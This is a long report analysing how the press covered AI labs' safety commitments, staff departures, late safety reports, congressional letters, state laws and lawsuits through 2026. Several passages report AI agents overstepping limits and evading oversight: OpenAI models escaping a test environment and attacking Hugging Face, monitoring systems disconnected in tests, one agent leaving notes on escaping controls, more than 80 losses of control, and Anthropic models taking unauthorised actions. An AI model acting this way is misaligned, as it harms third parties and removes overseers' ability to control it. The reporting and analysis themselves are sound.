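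Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, on 12 February, a week after OpenAI released its model. Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on a set of abstract puzzles, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told Gallagher that the evaluations of the older model still applied, then that Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

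Fortune had good reasons to prefer the OpenAI story. OpenAI had conceded in its system card that its safeguards might look inadequate, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had broken a law, while the case against Google depended on a guess about which model was running.

No one appears to have systematically counted the critical stories about safety at each lab. Pairs like this one can show that outlets treated similar events differently, but not how often they do so. A proper count would have to treat the many articles that repeat one original report as a single story.

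The table gives a leading example of each kind of event at each lab. A dash means there is no well-known case, though there may be lesser-known ones.

| Lab | Departures and team changes | Late safety reports | Changed policies | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | End of the Superalignment team, 2024 | GPT-4o, 87 days | New clause about rivals, 2025 | – |
| Anthropic | Exits of Sharma and Coxon, 2026 | – | End of the pledge to pause, 2026 | One set of tests, 3 days |
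| Google DeepMind | Transfer of a 90-person team, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22 days | End of the weapons pledge, 2025 | – |
| Meta | Break-up of the Responsible AI team, 2023 | Muse Spark, possibly 20 days | New safety framework, 2026 | – |
| xAI | Exit of half the founders by February 2026 | Grok 4, 42 days | Revised frameworks, 2025 and 2026 | Safety framework, 102 days |

### xAI's late framework

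xAI published only a draft safety framework, much of it placeholders, for the Seoul deadline in February 2025, and gave itself until 10 May to finish. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported for TechCrunch on 13 May that the company had missed this date, crediting the Midas Project. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported the missed deadline a day later.

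The finished framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days late. It included a rule, which anyone could check, that xAI would release a system only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later, Gallagher writes, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a coding model, but a post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the framework stated the rule without exceptions.

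This is a clearer breach than the one Fortune reported at OpenAI, because one sentence and two numbers are enough to show it. But it may matter less, because the rule xAI seems to have broken would probably have protected few people. The same post, republished as AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with" catastrophic misalignment.

xAI has drawn bigger headlines when reporters could set its conduct against its founder's words. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the missing report with Musk's warning that AI was more "dangerous than nukes".

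### Who was to blame for safety at xAI?

Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety at xAI, announced his exit on 10 February 2026, the day after Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic. Scripps News named only OpenAI and Anthropic in its headline about that week's departures. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that half of xAI's founders had left, and presented this as a possible complication for the stock market listing of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had acquired xAI. Ba thanked Musk in his farewell post, so an outlet that had only the post would have had little reason to call his exit a protest.

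The Verge then found former employees who did complain about safety. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Futurism's *Safety Last* attributed the complaints to "several former staffers", but The Decoder's summary mentions two, both unnamed. Musk said he had reorganised the company to make it faster. He also replied that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026).

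Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, has since made the accusation under his own name, but he blames Ba, whereas The Verge's source blamed Musk. Kim sued the company in June 2026, saying Ba had fired him the previous September, just before he was due to give the leadership a presentation on safety. According to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored him. If Kim is right, Ba should not be counted among the safety leaders who quit in protest. Kim and The Verge's source could both be partly right, since a chief executive can ask for tests and still object to the restrictions that follow from them.

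Kim wants damages, and xAI did not immediately comment. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) is a Korea Daily story about testimony that a former xAI engineer, apparently Kim, gave to New York City Council that October. Its headline was "Former Engineer Exposes Grok Risks and Wrongful Termination", though nobody has proved Kim's claims.

xAI says in its *Trust & Safety* page that it tests models throughout development and actively hires safety researchers. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there, though xAI had not answered its latest survey.

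### Meta's safety teams, reported as cost cutting

Meta has closed or reduced such teams at least three times. In 2022 it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in its products. Fortune (2022) described this as part of an effort to cut costs. In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to the group that builds generative AI. The Decoder reported that a spokesman told the press the change would let Meta "better scale to meet our future needs".

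OpenAI used much the same defence when it closed the Superalignment team six months later, and that closure received far more coverage. Meta did receive criticism, including in headlines such as ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*. But no Meta team leader resigned with a quotable accusation, and Meta had not promised the team a fixed share of resources. News of Meta's decision also came out in the month that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Meta had, however, made a vague promise to the White House four months earlier that it would empower its trust and safety teams.

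The best-documented Meta story is NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). NPR obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of the reviews that check new features for risks to privacy, children and society. Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", but the documents showed it was considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, warned on the record that product teams are not privacy experts and that self-assessment can become box-ticking. He had left Meta in 2022, so he was assessing the plan as an outsider.

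That October, Meta dismissed more than 100 people from its risk organisation, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). The chief privacy officer who had announced the automation said it had made compliance "more accurate and reliable". Some coverage, such as Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025), treated the cuts mainly as news about jobs. Most of these employees reviewed privacy and content risks, so their work was not equivalent to research on controlling superintelligence.

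It is unclear from Meta's newest safety documents when the company first published its safety report on Muse Spark. Meta launched the model on 8 April 2026, and Fortune (2026) repeated the company's statement that it had undergone extensive evaluation. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented a safety report for the model the same day, but Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 28 April. This may be the date of a revision. If it is the date of first publication, Meta was about as late as Google had been with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a delay that led 60 British lawmakers to complain. A copy of the page archived on launch day would settle the question.

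Meta also replaced its safety framework that day, calling the new one "more rigorous". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers named Meta as one of four labs that had weakened or voided pledges to pause. TIME had reported Anthropic's rewrite as an exclusive two months earlier, probably because Anthropic had made its pledge central to its reputation and Meta had not.

### Google DeepMind and the talent war

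In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The Journal relied on an internal email and message-board posts, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. The move raised concerns inside the company that the team would lose independence and become less able to spot risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

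OpenAI had put its safety teams under its head of research a month earlier. Google instead moved its safety team closer to its lobbyists in the organization. Staff at both companies had reason to ask who would support them in a disagreement.

Outlets have mostly covered departures from DeepMind as a contest for talent. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind modern language models, was leaving for OpenAI. This framing fits someone who joins a competitor. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost in mid-2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Stories about safety exits usually lack figures like these.

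When Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive that August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) stressed model delays and pressure from competitors. The Verge quoted two outside critics who suspected that Google's Pentagon deal had contributed to his move and to the scientist Jeff Dean's exit. Both critics were inferring the men's motives.

### Chinese labs

The prominent English-language stories about Chinese labs' safety commitments start from Western scorecards. Kulp's Fortune story, for instance, mentioned DeepSeek because the Future of Life Institute had graded it.

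Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments, but METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with published frameworks included no Chinese company. Reporters could therefore have written the same story about Zhipu as about xAI, without an inside source. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the original signatories, so they had not made the same promise.

Chinese rules require AI providers to remove unlawful content, retrain models where necessary and report incidents to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute explained these rules to its reviewers so they would not judge Chinese labs only by the American and European habit of publishing voluntary policies. However, the rules mainly cover content rather than catastrophic risk.

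The institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek or Z.ai. It also found none at Mistral, a French company, so language and Chinese politics can't fully explain the lack of records. Staff may be content or afraid, or few reporters may have asked.

### Why does OpenAI get so many critical stories?

A lab's popularity and its safety promises only partly explain how the press covers it. ChatGPT's popularity makes OpenAI newsworthy, but Meta's apps have billions of users and its risk teams have attracted less attention. Gallagher considers Anthropic's original policy the strongest safety commitment any leading lab had made, yet Anthropic faced less criticism for years.

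Whether former staff speak out explains more of the difference in coverage. Most signatories of "A Right to Warn" came from OpenAI, and its former employees supplied the counts, contracts and quotations behind the main stories of 2024. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in July 2024 and no wave of complaints followed, so being free to speak is not enough to produce critics. But legal threats can keep people quiet. An emergency arbitration ruling exposes Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta director who wrote a critical memoir, to a $50,000 penalty each time she disparages the company.

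The 2023 board crisis probably mattered because it divided OpenAI's staff, and some of those who left became sources. Lawsuits came too late to explain the early coverage, but they led to more in 2026, when Musk's case put OpenAI's leaders under oath. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* noted that in the trial's first week, lawyers only hinted at the racist and sexual material that Musk's own chatbot had produced. Kim's lawsuit could bring out similar documents about xAI.

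OpenAI's conduct also partly explains the difference in coverage. No other leading lab is known to have threatened to cancel the vested equity of staff who refused to sign an exit agreement.

### Had Anthropic escaped criticism?

In September 2026 Nolan wrote that Anthropic had "largely avoided these rebukes", meaning public resignations by researchers who warn of catastrophe, and that most criticism had been aimed at OpenAI. Nolan gave no count. The remark fits the known resignations up to the end of 2025, but it no longer described coverage of Anthropic in general, because in February 2026 Sharma had resigned with a partly critical letter and TIME had reported the end of Anthropic's pledge to pause.

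When Coxon left that September, serving colleagues confirmed some of what he said, which was new. Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions outside their tests, and the company was preparing to sell shares. Reporters now had named insiders, a recent incident and a financial reason to look closely, much as they had at OpenAI.

### A lab that promises little can break little

Suppose one lab makes 20 safety promises and breaks two, while another makes two and breaks one. A count of broken promises makes the first lab look twice as bad, although it kept 90 per cent of its promises and the second kept half. Percentages can also mislead, because a lab could make a single easy promise, keep it and score 100 per cent.

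A company that worries about headlines therefore has a reason to promise less. No lab is known to have admitted doing this, but Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described a related pressure. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because acknowledging those abilities could force a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

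Laws that require companies to follow their own frameworks can have the same effect. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with California's SB 53 just before the law took effect, and left its more detailed policy voluntary.

Coverage of unkept commitments can favor labs that made none. Reporters can reduce this bias by asking every lab the same questions about its conduct, such as whether it published a safety report on the day it released a model, who tested the model, and whether the testers could have stopped the release.

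## What did the reporting change?

A news story is more likely to have caused a change if the change came after it, the people who made the change cited it, and nothing else explains the change equally well. OpenAI's reversal on its exit agreements is the benchmark for a strong case, because it came within a week of Vox's first article and the company announced it in a statement to Vox. OpenAI said it had noticed the equity clause a month earlier, but it did not release its former staff until the stories appeared.

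### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress have openly relied on reporters. In July 2024 Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues told Sam Altman they were writing about "recent reports". Six of the nine footnotes in their letter (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024) cite the press, for a total of eight articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post, Vox, Fortune and Politico. Without those articles, the senators would have had little reason to ask about compute or exit agreements, since OpenAI had not announced a problem with either.

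OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied nine days later, and The Washington Post published his letter. He defended the compute pledge without giving a figure. He was more specific about exit agreements, writing that OpenAI had sent staff a second notice that July and updated the relevant documents. The senators' letter might have prompted these steps, but so might the whistleblowers' complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which the Post had reported earlier that month.

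The senators also asked whether OpenAI would let US agencies test its next model before release. By 8 August the company was "moving towards an agreement" to give the US AI Safety Institute early access, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Companies and agencies rarely get that close to an agreement in two weeks, so the talks had probably begun before the letter, and the senators may only have sped up the announcement.

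Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan used that wording from OpenAI in their own letter to Altman, which opened with a quotation from The New York Times. They cited the same Times article, Kevin Roose's report on the "Right to Warn" signatories, in at least eight footnotes, so the number of footnotes makes their evidence look much broader than it was. Their questions were harder to answer vaguely than the senators' earlier ones, because they asked how many reports OpenAI's staff hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and who could veto a release.

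Two letters from 2026 concern the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 August, 29 House members wrote to Altman (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). They took the basic facts from announcements by OpenAI and Hugging Face, and relied on press reports for details OpenAI had left out. Politico had reported that the models were loose on the internet for four days and attacked a second company. Reuters had reported that monitoring systems were disconnected in earlier tests, and that one agent left notes on how others could escape OpenAI's controls.

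The House members also asked about the misalignment safeguards missing from GPT-5.3-Codex, but they credited neither Fortune nor the Midas Project. They could have found the same facts in OpenAI's system card.

In a letter on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an OpenAI employee who had told TIME that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked for a list of those incidents. He also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had given its outside investigators data on only one week of the agents' activity (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Other evidence came from outside the press, including nearly 20,000 posts by AI agents that researchers found on an abandoned German website.

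OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly to the last three letters. Other sources partly answered two of the letters' questions. The House members had asked whether anyone warned OpenAI before the attack, and in September The New York Times reported that two employees had. The House members and Blumenthal had also asked how often OpenAI's models had escaped their limits. In November, California disclosed that OpenAI had admitted to the state's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California had issued subpoenas, which have legal force, unlike letters from members of Congress.

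### Did the stories lead to new laws?

Three measures deal with the problems reporters had described. California and New York have each enacted one, and the third is a bill in Congress.

| Measure | Safety frameworks | Penalties and remedies | Employees who report danger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | The largest developers must publish one and follow it | Up to $1 million per violation | No retaliation against staff who work on safety risks; an anonymous reporting channel | In force since January 2026 |
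| RAISE Act, New York | A similar duty | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | No protection of its own | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, federal | None | Reinstatement and double back pay for the employee | No retaliation against employees or contractors | Introduced in May 2025; not known to have passed |

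Under SB 53, a developer that breaks a safety commitment can also be breaking the law, which was part of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that Nolan reported. The law also addresses unannounced edits by requiring a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

The evidence that news reporting led to SB 53 is weak. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, had introduced an earlier bill to require safety protocols. He did so in February 2024, three months before the stories about OpenAI's exit agreements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and commissioned an expert report, which the legislature cited in SB 53. The legislature also found that not all developers were reporting on safety consistently. Journalists reported much the same in 2025 about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, but the legislature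 did not name those cases or the articles about them.

New York's legislature first approved a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated lower fines and brought the bill closer to California's SB 53. SB 53 therefore shaped the final act more than any news story did.

The federal bill has the clearest connection to the reporting. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements on 1 August 2024, and Warren and Trahan cited his letter a week later. He introduced the bill nine months after writing the letter, with Schatz among the co-sponsors. Grassley said too many people working in AI felt unable to speak up. Employees could not sign away the rights the bill would give them, so OpenAI could not have used much of its old exit agreement against them. They could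 also report a serious danger that broke no law, as the "Right to Warn" signatories had wanted. But the bill has changed nothing so far, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

SB 53 and the federal bill protect people who report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not people who talk to journalists. Neither would protect the insiders who told The Washington Post about GPT-4o's one-week test.

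SB 53 also protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have qualified. The danger they report must generally involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who knew only that a safety review had been skipped would have trouble meeting that test.

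### Lawsuits

The evidence suggests that the Hugging Face attack, rather than two years of critical stories, led to California's suit against OpenAI in November 2026. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported for NPR that the attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the attack.

In the opening paragraphs of the complaint, the California Attorney General relies on the attack, similar incidents that came to light later, and OpenAI's admission about the 80 losses of control. The state mentions the press there only to criticize it, arguing that "public reporting" and OpenAI's own statements had evoked science-fiction fantasies of rogue AI, when the attack was a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment.

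The state quotes "current and former employees of OpenAI" on the risk of an irreversible loss of control. AInauten's *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of ‘catastrophic’ loss of control*, an aggregator's summary, attributes the same sentence to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined the board of the company's nonprofit foundation. The quote is a warning about the future, not testimony about what happened in July. The state also blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Jan Leike wrote something similar when he resigned in 2024, but the state doesn't mention him in those paragraphs.

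California's legal argument could still matter to reporters who cover safety commitments. The state says OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. If a court agrees, a company could be liable for an untrue safety promise even when the promise was voluntary and no AI law covers it. OpenAI responded that it is working on the problem and that every major AI lab faces it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

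Florida relied on the press much more directly when it sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cited a New Yorker article published eight weeks earlier. It said the magazine had "exposed" Altman's "pattern of deception and disregard for safety", and quoted an unnamed board member's description of him as "unconstrained by truth".

Florida also used the story of the Superalignment team in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that the state compared the 20 per cent of compute OpenAI pledged with the 1 to 2 per cent the team reportedly received. Fox Business, too, left out that the pledge covered only compute "secured to date".

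The New Yorker probably didn't cause the lawsuit, though. Most of the complaint is about harm to people who used ChatGPT, including teenagers, and about advertising that presented it as reliable. Reporters and researchers had also documented many of those problems, but in stories about the product rather than about safety teams or commitments. The New Yorker helped Florida argue that Altman was personally to blame. The state will need evidence beyond the article, because courts generally don't accept a news story as proof of the events in it.

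A private lawsuit filed the same month drew on the reporting and went beyond it. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes Leike's resignation post and one of the Post's sources on the GPT-4o tests. It also alleges that OpenAI had "compressed months of safety testing into a single week". The Post reported a week of testing, but the procedure was new, so it is unclear where the "months" come from.

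### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's posts on 8 September 2026 immediately changed what politicians talked about. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported in Axios that within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee.

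It is harder to say how much of this was due to Coxon, because the Hugging Face attack had already put AI on the agenda that summer. The order of events helps to separate their effects.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic calls for an option to slow or pause development | Neither |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI admits that its models were responsible | – |
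| Late July | More than 1,000 tech workers ask Washington to support a coordinated slowdown | The attack, at least in part |
| August | House members and state attorneys general demand answers from OpenAI | The attack |
| August | OpenAI halts training of its latest models for two weeks | The attack |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | – |
| 9 September | Blumenthal writes to Altman | The attack |
| 9–11 September | Dozens of members of Congress call for action | Coxon and his colleagues |
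| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for AI companies to slow down | Unclear |
| October | Six AI companies sign an accord with the White House | Unclear |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | The attack |

Company leaders already thought a slowdown was worth discussing and did not need Coxon to persuade them. Before either event, Anthropic had called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported in June. Amodei signed the July appeal, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. His September essay therefore repeated a position he already held, although he may have published it that week because so many people were paying attention.

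The same AFP report quoted a post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calling for "extreme caution" and for governments to make international coordination a top priority. AFP dated the post to 13 September, which must be wrong because the report appeared on 9 September. Pachocki may have written the post before Coxon resigned, so it can't be counted as a response to the resignation.

Officials who took formal steps mostly cited the attack. A coalition of state attorneys general had demanded information from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Blumenthal's letter to Altman, written the day after Coxon's posts, did not mention Coxon. An attack gives officials a victim, a date and possibly a crime to investigate. Coxon had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly but had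 not described a particular act that officials could investigate.

Several bills that came up after the resignation also had earlier origins. Representative Ted Lieu was promoting a bill he had already written with a Republican colleague, which would require developers to build a human-operated "kill switch" into AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Casar had led the August letter about the Hugging Face attack, in which he and his colleagues asked for federal guardrails. AFP reported that the pause bill had already been introduced, but two days later Solender quoted Sanders saying it was still to come.

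The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) gave Coxon much more credit. It claimed that his resignation had brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate onto the same bill, something ten years of hearings and vetoed bills "hadn't managed". That is an exaggeration, because six senators from both parties had already backed the whistleblower bill in May 2025, and Blumenthal introduced his bill on evaluating AI risks with Josh Hawley, a Republican, that September.

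Congress did little before the November elections. When Solender wrote, the House had only four more days in session, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. President Trump largely dismissed the warnings as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, Washington Examiner, 2026). Many Democrats said they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority, and they have since won both houses.

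The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* credited the resignation with propelling AI risk "into the Public Eye". That claim is better supported than most, because many people saw the posts and members of Congress quickly repeated them. But the attack also contributed to the attention. Huamani's Associated Press story on the resignation also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced break-ins by their models that summer and had paused some of their tests, which gave readers who had never heard of Coxon a recent reason to believe him.

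### Unwanted effects

Critical stories could also make labs promise less, share less or frighten their staff. There is some evidence that all of these have happened, but little that the reporting caused them.

Anthropic loosened its promises in February 2026, but it blamed its competitors and slow governments, not the press. The risk of a fine of up to $1 million under SB 53 is also a more direct reason to word a promise loosely than the risk of a critical story.

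The limits OpenAI reportedly placed on the outside investigation and the redacted messages it gave California are signs of secrecy, but one would also expect both from a company facing lawsuits. OpenAI was also strict about leaks before most of the critical coverage began. In April 2024, a month before the exit-agreement stories, it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks.

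The dismissals of October 2026 are more worrying. In a letter to Altman, Senator Blumenthal called the new Astra model "less monitorable" and cited a public post by Tomek Korbak, who was still at OpenAI. About three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed him. The company gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the letter played any part. But a colleague who noticed the sequence might decide not to post about the next model.

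Before the dismissals, staff had been getting bolder. Far more OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 letter than had signed "A Right to Warn" two years earlier. The earlier reporting may have helped, since it led OpenAI to drop its threat to employees' equity. If far fewer OpenAI employees sign the next such letter, the dismissals would be an obvious explanation.

Dramatic warnings can also put off the people they are meant to persuade. A senior Democrat on a congressional committee anonymously told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine "their credibility". The lawmaker still supported a select committee on AI, but for the practical reason that it would save other members' staff from having to learn the subject.

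## What do critics say this coverage gets wrong?

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 led several writers to criticise the journalists who covered it. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, an Irish Times media column, Linehan (2026) complained that coverage of the AI debate left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Others made more specific complaints, many of which also apply to earlier stories about AI labs.

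### Do warnings advertise the product?

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) called the warnings from Coxon and his colleagues "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that makes a technology look powerful. Jones also accused journalists of repeating round numbers, such as a 10 per cent chance of extinction, without asking for evidence. Ball wrote in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the extinction story was "imposed by the AI industry itself".

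Jones had a point about the numbers, because a percentage in a headline looks like a measurement but is one person's guess. But Jones also wrote that none of the dangers the industry had warned about, including loss of control, had "come to pass", even though OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face three months earlier.

Bode (2026) went further in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accusing the press of falsely telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. But the widely quoted warnings from Coxon and Evan Hubinger were about what AI might do within a decade, and didn't depend on software being aware. Bode also wrote that nobody was slowing down, although OpenAI had halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August.

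Alarming forecasts may well help a company sell its products, even when the forecaster is sincere. But Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence would have been an odd way to promote the company just before a share sale. The criticism also doesn't fit most stories about safety commitments. Jones cited a saying, credited to George Orwell, that journalism is printing what someone does not want printed. The stories about OpenAI's exit agreements and its one-week safety test meet that standard.

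### Do they crowd out present harms?

Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI companies, told the BBC that the companies' warnings draw attention away from "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Bode made much the same complaint about reporters.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether such headlines have this effect on readers. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI causing a catastrophe, its immediate harms or its benefits, while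 a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment people rated AI as more capable of causing those too. The second experiment gave some evidence of distraction, as people who saw the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

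This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But the participants saw only five headlines, while the critics worry about weeks of coverage. The experiments also can't show whether an editor who assigns a reporter to cover Coxon drops a story about data centre pollution.

Researchers would have to count articles to answer that. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a 2025 study of AI risks in the news, sorted articles from several countries into categories of risk and calculated each category's share of a country's total. The shares differed significantly between countries for every category except privacy and security. The sorting was fairly accurate, with scores ranging from 0.76 for risks in how people interact with AI to 1.00 for failures and limitations of AI systems, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

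*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, another 2025 study, compared news from richer and poorer parts of the world and noted that earlier research on AI news had largely neglected risks. Both studies came out before Coxon resigned and are about AI risks in general. A test of crowding out would have to compare the number of stories about present harms before and after a burst of coverage of extinction risk.

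### Can accurate facts mislead?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thought Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker article about Sam Altman was mostly fair, but he placed it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism. He thought they could have cut a fair number of things, and that some of the framing was "more of a gotcha than I would like".

For example, the reporters asked to interview OpenAI researchers who worked on "existential safety", meaning the prevention of catastrophes such as human extinction. A company representative asked what they meant and said, "That's not, like, a thing." Readers could easily conclude that OpenAI had given up such work. Mowshowitz was somewhat sympathetic to the representative, because the term isn't standard, and pointed out that OpenAI does a good deal of alignment research. But he also thought the representative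 should have understood the question, and that no reporter would have left out the answer.

The article also describes Altman's $27 million mansion and its panoramic views, which have no bearing on whether he told the truth.

In the reporters' defence, anyone describing a pattern of behaviour has to choose examples, and the reporters printed many of Altman's denials. Not all of their examples counted against him. Mowshowitz found their account of Altman's break with Elon Musk consistent with Altman's version but not with Musk's.

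In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus praised the article as "strong reporting" and did not criticize its framing. He had long argued that Altman should not be trusted, and he presented the article as vindication. Mowshowitz also distrusts Altman, so his criticism of the framing is more informative than Marcus's praise.

### People instead of models

Bode complained that the Coxon coverage relied on chief executives' comments and the "vibes" of a man who had spent four months at Anthropic. This is a fair objection to stories that treated Coxon's background as proof. But Bode also criticised journalists for not asking Coxon how he had voted, and the answer would have helped readers even less in judging whether AI models are safe.

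In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, AI researcher Lambert (2026) set out the argument behind fears of self-improving AI. According to this argument, progress is fast and depends heavily on AI tools, which already outperform people in fields such as mathematics. On this view, AI will therefore do more and more of the work of improving itself, until it outperforms people in every relevant field.

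Lambert answered that this underestimates how much human decisions slow down building models and allocating resources. In Lambert's view, AI still has serious weaknesses in intuition and creativity, so self-improvement will bring smaller returns than many lab researchers expect. Lambert considered human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but took seriously disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

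Readers needed an argument like this to assess Coxon's warning, whether or not they ended up agreeing with it. Jones simply wrote that there was no evidence of self-improvement, which is an overstatement. Lambert accepts that labs already benefit from using AI to develop AI, but disputes how far the process will go.

Reporters often have good reasons to write about people instead of technical details. Even METR, with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, could not reliably estimate how long a task the model could handle. Reporters can more easily establish that an executive misled a colleague about a safety review, and this matters when the public has to rely on the company's word. But they can cover technical details when a lab publishes them, as Fortune did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

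### What about the staff who stay?

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of a lab's staff. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" made a version of this objection after The New Yorker's article, according to thezvi. Roon, who works on alignment, wrote that the company's alignment team was "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs" there. Roon added that when specific teams close, it "usually has more to do with people than functions".

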